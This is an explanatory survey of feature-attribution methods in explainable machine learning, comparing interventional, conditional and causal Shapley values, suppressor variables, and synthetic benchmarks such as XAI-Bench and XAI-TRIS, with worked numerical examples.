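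Interventional scores can also be misleading when averaged over a whole dataset. In another example from Frye and colleagues, one feature can represent disease severity, a second treatment intensity, and the label death. Severely ill patients get more treatment, so treatment is associated with a higher death rate overall but a slightly lower one among equally ill patients. The average interventional score for treatment is negative, wrongly suggesting that the feature makes the model less accurate, because the score gives too much weight to rare combinations such as mild illness with intensive treatment. On the real distribution of patients, treatment adds information and its conditional score is positive.

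### Experiments that start from a definition

A simulation cannot settle which of the two value functions is right if it uses one of them to calculate the correct scores. For example, Aas and colleagues defined the "true" Shapley values conditionally and measured errors against them. For a linear model with three normally distributed features, the original SHAP method did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, its average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best alternative. The tenth feature had no influence on the labels, but its true score under the conditional definition is generally not zero.

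Janzing and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They took the correct attribution for each feature in a linear model to be its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, which is the interventional score. In one test, they picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion measurements, trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The conditional scores, which they estimated with Aas and colleagues' software, were further from the correct scores than the interventional scores were.

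Each team found the other's preferred scores inaccurate, but the results do not contradict each other, because each experiment measured how well a method estimates a quantity the team had chosen beforehand.

The choice of value function can reverse the explanation a customer receives. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the risk of default the most according to the conditional scores and lowered it the most according to the original SHAP method.

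### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional value functions should depend on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data, and that neither is right in general. They describe interventional attribution as "true to the model" and conditional attribution as "true to the data", and compare the two in three experiments with linear models.

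One experiment used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Attributions were then calculated for these four inputs and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with features that the model does use. Including it also made the conditional scores of the other features relatively smaller. The conditional scores for a fixed model therefore depend on which features the analyst includes in the attribution.

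Chen and colleagues say this could help check whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They admit that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find substitutes for such a feature.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan data to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default, which are linear in the features in such a model, fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

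That result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature's average replaces its value. The experiment fairly tests whether a ranking describes the model, but it does not show that an applicant could follow the advice, because reducing one debt may also change several other entries on the application.

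For the third experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing those genes' activity and adding noise. They trained a lasso regression on the result, ranked the genes by their average absolute scores, and counted how many of the 40 causal genes appeared near the top. The conditional ranking included more of them up to each position in the list.

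As with the duplicate columns, the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be causal. Conditional attribution gives some credit to the dropped genes, just as it gave 0.4 to $x_2$ in the two-feature example. This helps when the lasso has kept a non-causal gene, but it also gives credit to genes that are merely correlated with a causal one.

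The loan test scores attributions against the model, while the gene test scores them against the labelling rule. The two winning methods are therefore suited to different questions, as Chen and colleagues intended. Combining the results into a single ranking of attribution methods would average over two ground truths.

The gene test also depends heavily on how the model is trained. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight over correlated features. Interventional attribution then found more of the causal genes than it had with the lasso, and did about as well as conditional attribution of the lasso. The attribution method was the same and no more faithful than before, but its score rose because the new model relied on more of the causal genes.

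The elastic net also took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculations took six hours on a laptop. For a biologist who only wants to find the genes, this is a strong reason to change the model and keep the simpler attribution method.

### Exact conditional values in XAI-Bench

The conditional distributions of real data are not known exactly, and they are hard to estimate when there are many features. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* by generating the features from known distributions. Their library, XAI-Bench, offers normal distributions, mixtures of normals, and categorical distributions.

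In the normal case, the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones has a standard formula. If $\mu$ contains the means and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances, the unknown features again follow a normal distribution, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu_{\bar S} + A\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - A\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}, \qquad \text{where } A = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$$

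In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ given $x_2 = 1$. Liu and colleagues print a plus sign in the covariance formula, which would raise the variance to 1.64. The correct sign is minus, as in the paper by Aas and colleagues.

To find the correct scores for a trained model, the library draws values for the unknown features from this distribution, runs the model on the completed inputs and averages the outputs. It repeats this for every subset of known features and puts the averages into the Shapley formula. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, which limits this to datasets with fairly few features. The benchmark's GT-Shapley score is the correlation between these correct scores and the ones an attribution method returns.

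GT-Shapley thus takes its ground truth from the trained model and not from the labelling rule. By default, however, it uses the conditional value function, so a correct interventional attribution can fail. The library's linear datasets give the first feature a weight of 0, the second a weight of 1, the third a weight of 2, and so on, with the same correlation between every pair. Suppose there are three features with a correlation of 0.5, and a model has learned the rule exactly. For the input (2, 1, 1), the scores are:

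| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Interventional score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional score | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The feature that the model ignores has the highest conditional score. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 2$ would expect both other features to be 1, which gives an expected output of 3. The actual output is also 3, so $x_1$ gets all the credit whenever it comes first.

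An exact interventional attribution would have a GT-Shapley score of −0.5 for this input, even though it reproduces the weights perfectly. For the input (1, 1, 1), the conditional scores are 0.58, 1 and 1.42, and the same interventional attribution gets a perfect score of 1. The correlation does not show that $x_1$ matters under the conditional definition but not under the interventional one.

The published results also depend on the value function. For a neural network trained on nonlinear data with a correlation of 0.5, shapr, the software from Aas and colleagues, scored 0.93 on GT-Shapley and SHAP scored 0.81. On data simulated to resemble wine quality ratings, they scored 0.945 and 0.825 for a decision tree. Liu and colleagues attribute the first difference to shapr accounting for correlations. But the ground-truth attributions account for correlations in the same way, so the test cannot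 show that doing so makes an attribution more faithful.

Liu and colleagues offer an interventional version of every measure in the library. Following Chen and colleagues, they recommend these versions for questions about a model's decisions. A user who switches to them would expect SHAP to do better.

### Causes in the world

Neither value function accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) includes these effects by applying the $do$ operator to the real quantities instead of the model's inputs, so setting a feature also changes everything that the feature causes. Its value function is written the same way as the interventional one, $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but the two are equal only if the known features have no effect on the unknown ones.

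The model $f(x) = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8 shows the difference. Four causal stories can produce exactly the same data:

| Relation between the features | Conditional | Causal | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| something else causes both | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| each affects the other | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

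Changing $x_2$ in the world changes the model's output only if $x_2$ affects $x_1$, in which case $x_2$ receives 0.4 for its indirect effect. Its direct effect is zero in all four rows.

Heskes and colleagues object that interventional attribution shows only direct effects and so overlooks root causes, such as a genetic marker that works through other features. They illustrate this with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional attribution explained both predictions similarly, mainly by temperature. Causal attribution also gave weight to the season, which affects temperature, and so reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

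A benchmark for causal Shapley values would need the trained model, the distribution of the features and the causal relations among them. Someone who creates a synthetic dataset knows all three, but someone with real data usually has to assume the causal relations. The correct scores would depend on both the model and how the data were generated, since two identical datasets with different causal histories could require different scores for the same model.

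Rozenfeld uses this line of work to argue against conditional attribution. *Asymmetric Shapley values* counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the scores in the example are 1 and 0, and if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the two pairs gives 0.6 and 0.4, which is the conditional result. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional attribution treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and is fundamentally unsound.

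This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the 0.4 as an effect of $x_2$. Frye and colleagues instead interpret conditional scores as the model's dependence on the information a feature contains. On that reading, the 0.4 involves no causal claim, because $x_2$ does help someone guess the model's output. The score still gives no reason to think the model uses $x_2$.

Sarpong and Commey treat the value function as one of several modelling choices that every study should report. They argue that disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. A method's low benchmark score can therefore count as an error only if the method and the correct attributions use the same value function.

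A method's name does not always show whether it computes conditional or interventional importance. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision-tree models, has an interventional setting and a "path-dependent" one, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an empirical conditional expectation. In the drug consumption test, however, Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent scores roughly followed the interventional ones. In the test with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues measured TreeSHAP's average error against the conditional values as 1.181, almost the same as the 1.182 for the original method, which ignored the correlations.

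## Suppressor variables: used by the model, unrelated to the label

A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The two ground truths therefore differ even for the best possible model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age then affects the predictions, although age alone does not help predict the disease.

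### Deriving the best weights

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two features and a label $y$ that is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

The noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of the label. In one of the paper's examples, they have variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and correlation $c = 0.8$.

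Knowing $x_2$ alone leaves the probability of each label at 50%. But $x_2$ does give information about the noise in $x_1$, so a model can subtract some multiple $b$ of it:

$$x_1 - b\,x_2 = y + (n_1 - b\,n_2)$$

The label's part is the same for every $b$, so the best $b$ is the one that leaves the least noise. The variance of the remaining noise is

$$s_1^2 - 2b\,c\,s_1 s_2 + b^2 s_2^2$$

which is smallest at $b = c\,s_1/s_2 = 1.012$, where it equals $s_1^2(1 - c^2) = 0.288$. The best classifier therefore answers 1 when $x_1 - 1.012\,x_2$ is positive and −1 otherwise, and no nonlinear classifier makes fewer errors on these data.

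Wilming and colleagues rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives about 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. The feature unrelated to the label has the larger weight in absolute value. Which weight is larger depends on the units, since doubling all values of $x_2$ would halve its weight. But whatever the units, the weight of $x_2$ is zero only if the two noise terms are uncorrelated.

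Under the earlier definitions of data-generating ground truth, $x_2$ is strongly relevant because it is informative about the label once $x_1$ is known. It is neither an associated feature nor a cause of the label.

### How attribution methods score the suppressor

Take the input $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$. The value of $x_1$ is halfway between the two classes and gives no information about the label. The value of $x_2$ suggests that the noise in $x_1$ was about −1, so the label is almost certainly 1 (the probability is 99.9%). For the model $f(x) = x_1 - 1.012\,x_2$, the two value functions are:

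| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1.01 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The conditional value of $x_2$ alone is zero for every input, because the average of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $1.012\,x_2$ and the model subtracts exactly that amount. But once $x_1$ is known, adding $x_2$ raises the value from 0 to 1.01. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional Shapley values of 0.51 for each feature. The interventional values are 0 for $x_1$, which is at its average here, and 1.01 for $x_2$. A benchmark with only $x_1$ in its mask would score the conditional attribution 0.5 and the interventional one 0.

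Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for many other methods. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, all give $x_2$ a non-zero score when the noise terms are correlated. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is one of the exceptions. It calculates how much the average output varies with one feature when nothing else is known. For $x_2$, that average is the conditional value of $x_2$ alone, which is always zero.

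### The argument from purpose

Haufe and colleagues conclude from such results that current attribution methods are unfit for most of their intended uses. Their argument has five steps:

1. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change in the world.
2. All these purposes require information about how the data arose, and not only about the model.
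3. A method that serves them must therefore have the statistical association property.
4. Popular methods give importance to suppressor variables and so lack this property.
5. These methods therefore cannot reliably serve the purposes for which people use them.

In symbols, the statistical association property is

$$\text{feature } j \text{ receives importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Haufe and colleagues consider a statistical association with the label necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be important. A confounder that influences both the feature and the label can create this association even when the feature does not cause the label.

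The fourth step is a correct calculation. Realistic examples of users who draw conclusions about the world from an attribution support the second. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. The best model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who learns that sex was important to the prediction could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

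The third step goes too far, because a feature can cause the label without being associated with it. In the earlier XOR example, neither gene variant is associated with the disease on its own, so the property forbids giving importance to either. Yet changing either variant would change the outcome. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that attributions might help discover a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors.

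Weakening the property to allow features that are informative together with others would admit the gene variants, but it would also readmit $x_2$. Each is independent of the label on its own but informative in combination with other features. The variants affect the disease, while a suppressor affects only another feature, and a method needs causal information to tell them apart.

### The case for crediting the suppressor

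If the question is what the model relies on, crediting $x_2$ is correct. The output depends on $x_2$, so a method that always gave it zero attribution would violate the partial converse of the Dummy axiom.

This reliance has practical consequences. The classifier makes an error when the remaining noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. If the correlation between the noise terms changes to $\rho$ after training, while their variances and the model's weights stay the same, the variance of the remaining noise is $1.312 - 1.28\rho$. The error rates are then:

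| Correlation when the model is in use | Model with both features | Classifier with $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| 0.4 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 0 | 19.1% | 13.2% |

The model with both features is better only while the correlation stays above 0.4. In the medical example, the correlation could weaken at a clinic where most older patients take drugs that lower blood pressure. A developer who saw an attribution of zero for age would have no warning of this risk.

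Scrambling $x_2$ also removes its correlation with $x_1$, which raises the error rate from 3.1% to the same 19.1%. By Fisher and colleagues' ratio, with the error rate as the loss, the model's reliance on $x_2$ is about 6. Because the model relies on $x_2$, a method that credits $x_2$ is faithful to the model. Haufe and colleagues nonetheless count this sensitivity against tests that remove or alter features, because it makes such a method appear faithful.

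Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs may be interested in every feature that the model uses. In the two-feature example, a developer who replaced $x_2$ with its average because its score was zero would raise the error rate from 3.1% to 13.2%.

Their case is stronger when a regulator examines a hiring model that uses a protected attribute such as sex. The model might use sex as evidence about future work performance, or to remove an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another feature. The regulator may judge these uses very differently, and a non-zero attribution does not distinguish them. But the regulator first has to know that the model uses sex at all, and a score of zero would conceal that.

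### Editing an input and changing the world

Haufe and colleagues use an even simpler example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Let $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of $y$. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ then recovers $y$ exactly. For instance, $y$ could be the opening balance of a bank account, $x_2$ the month's spending and $x_1$ the closing balance, in euros:

| Case | Opening balance $y$ | Spending $x_2$ | Closing balance $x_1$ | Model output |
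|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 300 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| The customer spends 50 more | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| A clerk changes only the spending entry | 300 | 150 | 200 | 350 |

Haufe and colleagues point out that interventions on $x_2$ would not affect the model's output. This is true when the intervention changes actual spending, because additional spending lowers the closing balance by the same amount, but changing only the spending entry in the model's input does affect the output. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction between a real quantity and the number that represents it.

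The output is also statistically independent of spending, but only because the model uses the spending entry. A model that returned the closing balance alone would give a lower output whenever the customer spent more. So the model does not ignore $x_2$, but it would still be wrong to tell the customer that spending more would change the predicted balance. An auditor worried about data-entry errors needs to know how the entry affects the output, and the customer needs to know how the spending itself affects it.

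### Benchmarks with suppressors

When a benchmark's mask contains only features associated with the label, any attribution to a suppressor counts as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of this type in the paper that proposed the association criterion, generating 100 datasets of 1,000 8×8-pixel images at each of five signal strengths. The class signal appears in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A separate noise pattern, unrelated to the class, appears in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner carries no information about the class, but a model can use it to remove noise from the upper-left corner.

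They trained logistic regressions, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at the strongest signal, and compared the attributions with a mask of the class signal. The score was the probability that a pixel in the mask ranks above one outside it, so chance is 0.5. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, while methods that use the correlations in the data approached 1. Permutation importance gave the upper-right corner more importance than the lower-left one.

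Permutation importance measures how much each pixel affects the model's errors, so at least part of its low score must come from the model using pixels that the mask excludes. Its maps also highlight very few pixels, which lowers the score further.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear tasks. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. There are four tasks:

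| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes, but multiplied with the background instead of added to it |
| Translations and rotations | a T or an L, at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | a T and an L that are both lighter or both darker than the background, or one of each |

Each task has three types of background: independent noise in every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, and ImageNet photographs. The smoothed background creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape contains nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They trained up to three kinds of model on each combination (logistic regression, fully connected networks and convolutional networks)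 and applied sixteen attribution methods.

The accuracies suggest that the models used neighbouring pixels to cancel noise. In the linear task with independent noise, the signal had a weight of 0.03 in the image, and the three models' accuracies were between 87.9% and 90.1%. With smoothed noise, the signal's weight was only 0.02, yet all three accuracies were at least 99.9%. Some neighbouring pixels may lie inside the mask, so the accuracies do not show how much the models relied on pixels outside it.

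Attributions usually matched the masks less well with smoothed noise than with independent noise. Clark and colleagues found no method that was best overall. With smoothed backgrounds, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which finds edges in the image without using the model, on the XOR task and the task with translations and rotations. The shapes in the translation and rotation task are easy to see, which helps an edge filter. This also raises the possibility that attribution methods favour prominent shapes, which the same group later tested with watermarks.

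Clark and colleagues recognise that a model may use only part of the mask, so they include relevance mass accuracy (which they call importance mass accuracy). This helps with a model that recognises a T by two of its blocks, but not with one that also uses the background, because any attribution outside the mask lowers the score. They call such attributions false positives, which is correct with respect to the label, but the benchmark does not measure how many are also false with respect to the model.

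The XOR task also conflicts with the statistical association property. Each pixel of the T and the L is lighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half, so on its own it has no association with the label. Clark and colleagues state that their masks for this task match the association criterion, but strictly applied, the criterion would leave the masks empty. Their broader definition, which also includes features associated with the label "by construction", justifies the masks.

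### Attributions from patterns

One remedy for suppressors is a method from 2014 called Pattern, which scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the two-feature example, the covariance of $x_2$ with $x_1$ is 0.506. For the best model, the covariance of $x_2$ with the amount the model subtracts is also $1.012 \times 0.5 = 0.506$. The two cancel, so $x_2$ scores zero, while $x_1$ scores 1.29.

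The zero depends on the model's weights being optimal. Suppose another model uses only $x_1$ and returns it unchanged. Pattern now gives $x_2$ a score of 0.51, because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$:

| Model | Does it use $x_2$? | Pattern score of $x_1$ | Pattern score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - 1.012\,x_2$ | yes | 1.29 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | no | 1.80 | 0.51 |

The method gives $x_2$ no importance in the model that uses it and some importance in the model that does not. The second row violates both the Dummy axiom and the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues say that pattern-based methods satisfy the statistical association property under well-defined conditions, and this example shows why those conditions matter. A benchmark based on model reliance would mark both $x_2$ scores as wrong.

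*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to individual predictions of nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear approximation to the model around the input, as LIME does. It then takes real examples from the training data, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output. It uses this output instead of the true label because using the label would produce an explanation of the task, not the model.

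They illustrate the method with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent noise. The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. The best model calculates $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At the input (1, 2, 0), its slopes are 2, 1 and −1. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a variance of 1, multiplying these slopes by the features' covariance matrix gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores proportional to 2 and 1, and gives the suppressor a score of 0.

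This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method is supposed to use only those in the input's neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, and the scores become proportional to the original slopes, including the −1 for $x_3$. PatternLocal therefore removes the suppressor completely only if the neighbourhood is very wide, which makes the explanation less local.

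On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal came closer to the masks than the other methods in the XOR task and in most tests with translations and rotations. With smoothed backgrounds in the latter task, it was no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the model had to distinguish regular from irregular lesion shapes. They measured how far the attribution would have to move to match the mask, and what share of it lay outside the mask. Lower values are better for both:

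| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal has the smallest distance only when the comparison is limited to the highest scores, and even then most of its attribution lies outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues say its overall result is weak partly because it highlights many moderately important image segments.

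They also chose each method's settings by minimising the distance to the ground-truth masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings and LIME had one. Real brain scans have no such masks, so neither method could be tuned this way on them.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that no method can remove suppressors reliably from data and a model alone, because the difference between a suppressor and a useful feature is causal. They illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes, taken by patients who ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. The glucose reading is

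$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, but a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high reading. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. A conventional Shapley value gives carbohydrates a negative score, which a reader could mistake for a protective effect.

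Their proposal, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), changes how the calculation treats the other features. The importance of feature $X_j$ in the context of a set $S$ becomes

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The calculation still conditions on $X_j$, but it sets the features in $S$ instead of conditioning on them. Setting the glucose reading to 133 gives no information about what caused it, so the amount of breakfast no longer changes the probability of diabetes. The final score averages this difference over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

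With the numbers in Martin and Haufe's example (an average carbohydrate intake of 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and noise with a standard deviation of 10), two patients with a reading of 133 would get these scores, in percentage points:

| Carbohydrate intake | Probability of diabetes | Glucose, both methods | Carbohydrates, conventional | Carbohydrates, cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.6% | −0.1 | −13.3 | 0 |
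| 35 | 97.9% | +48.1 | +34.9 | 0 |

The conventional scores add up to the difference between the predicted probability and the 15% base rate, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values generally do not. The first patient's probability is 13.4 points below the base rate, but the cc-Shapley scores account for only 0.1 of those points. The zero for carbohydrates correctly reflects that breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes, but it leaves out the reason this patient's probability is so low, which is that a large breakfast explains the high reading.

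Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives zero to any feature that has no open path to the label in the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The method can still give credit to the two gene variants in the XOR example, because arrows lead from both to the disease. This departs, for good reason, from the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it. Martin and Haufe object that looking at one feature at a time misses interactions. Their example, the product of two random bits, doesn't quite show this because each bit alone is associated with the product, but the XOR example does.

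The method needs the correct causal graph, which researchers rarely have for real data. It also requires two fitted models for each feature and context, which becomes impractical with many features. Images are a further problem because the same pixel can represent different things in different images.

The cc-Shapley formula contains the label $Y$ but no trained model, so a model that uses both glucose and carbohydrates would receive the same scores as one that uses glucose alone. Martin and Haufe note that the model's output could replace the label, but they prefer the version that doesn't depend on a particular model. A doctor could use these scores to learn which measurements are related to diabetes, but a hospital checking what its software does when the breakfast entry is missing would need an attribution of the software itself.

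## Does high accuracy show that the model used the planted features?

When designers of planted-signal benchmarks infer from a model's accuracy that it uses the planted features, their argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing outside the mask carries information about the label, either alone or in combination.
2. The model predicts the label more accurately than is possible without the mask.
3. Therefore, the model uses something inside the mask.

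The inference is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than most overlap scores require. Benchmark designers can also easily leave information outside the mask by accident.

### How often the model could ignore the mask

If the model's answers never depended on the mask, its accuracy could not exceed the best accuracy that the remaining features allow. Accuracy above that limit therefore proves that the mask affects at least some answers.

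The same reasoning limits how often the model can ignore the mask. Take two equally common classes, and let $q$ be the share of inputs for which the model's answer would be the same whatever the mask contained. For these inputs, the answer depends only on features that are independent of the label, so it is correct half the time. For the other inputs, the model can at best always be correct. Its accuracy $a$ therefore satisfies

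$$a \le \tfrac12 q + (1 - q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le 2(1 - a)$$

A model with 95% accuracy can ignore the mask on at most 10% of inputs. The limit is twice the error rate because guesses made without the mask are correct half the time.

Accuracy must be measured on new data, because a network can memorise the backgrounds of its training images. The test set must also be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. If a model classifies 190 of 200 test images correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 91%, which raises the limit to 18%.

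A similar limit applies when the features outside the mask do carry some information. Let $c$ be the best accuracy possible without the mask. Someone who cannot see the mask could copy the model's answer wherever the model ignores the mask, and toss a coin elsewhere. This person's accuracy would be at least $a - \tfrac12(1 - q)$ and cannot exceed $c$, so

$$q \le 1 - 2(a - c)$$

| Best accuracy without the mask | Largest share ignored by a model with 95% accuracy | Largest share ignored by a model with 99% accuracy |
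|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 55% | 20% | 12% |
| 70% | 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

### A natural cue beside the planted one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted photographs of birds onto sky backgrounds and photographs of dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs. Because the network correctly classified 97% of test pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, they concluded that it had learned the planted association. Their stricter ground-truth mask assigns all the attribution to the background and none to the animal.

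But the animals are still in the training pictures, and the same type of network had reached 94% accuracy on birds and dogs without planted backgrounds. If 94% is the best accuracy possible without the background, even a perfect model would need to use the background in only 12% of the pictures. The test on empty backgrounds is better evidence because it shows that the background alone is enough for this network, although it does not show that the animal has no effect when both are present.

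Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. An attribution that gives much of the credit to the dog could therefore be faithful, although it would count as an error when scored against the mask. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to Yang's benchmark, in which objects appear in front of scenes. A model that classifies the scene can ignore an object associated with the label if the scene predicts the label perfectly.

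When a natural cue remains, a model can also rely heavily on the planted one with little change in its accuracy on ordinary test data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a faint watermark to 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. They measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the watermark reached 0.92 on similar test pictures, barely above the 0.90 of networks trained and tested without it. When the watermark was equally common in both classes of test pictures, however, the performance of the networks trained with it fell to 0.79, which showed that they relied on it.

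### Random labels and edited photographs

Zhou and colleagues deal with the natural cue by changing the labels. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then edit the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. If $r$ is 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original photograph predicts them. Any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the edit.

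With $r = 0.9$, a model can still reach 90% accuracy without the edit. Because the flips are random, it can't predict any image's new label from the photograph alone with more than 90% certainty. This gives a stricter limit than the table, $q \le (1 - a)/(1 - r)$, so a model with 95% accuracy can ignore the edit on at most half of the images. A small test set also matters more here, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right, while a model with a true accuracy of 50% has practically no chance.

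The mask also has to cover places that an edit could have changed but didn't. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark at the top, so an attribution to the top edge would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every feature that any of the edits could change.

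Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of eight bird species, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. They trained 100 networks with random labels, each on one pair and one of five edits: blurring the edges of the picture, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and they tested five attribution methods on these. They expected almost all of the attribution to fall inside the edited region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region. The regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so attribution spread evenly over the picture would have scored 40%.

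The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues also computed attributions at different stages of training. Only SHAP on images with the watermark gave the watermark region a steadily larger share of the attribution as accuracy rose.

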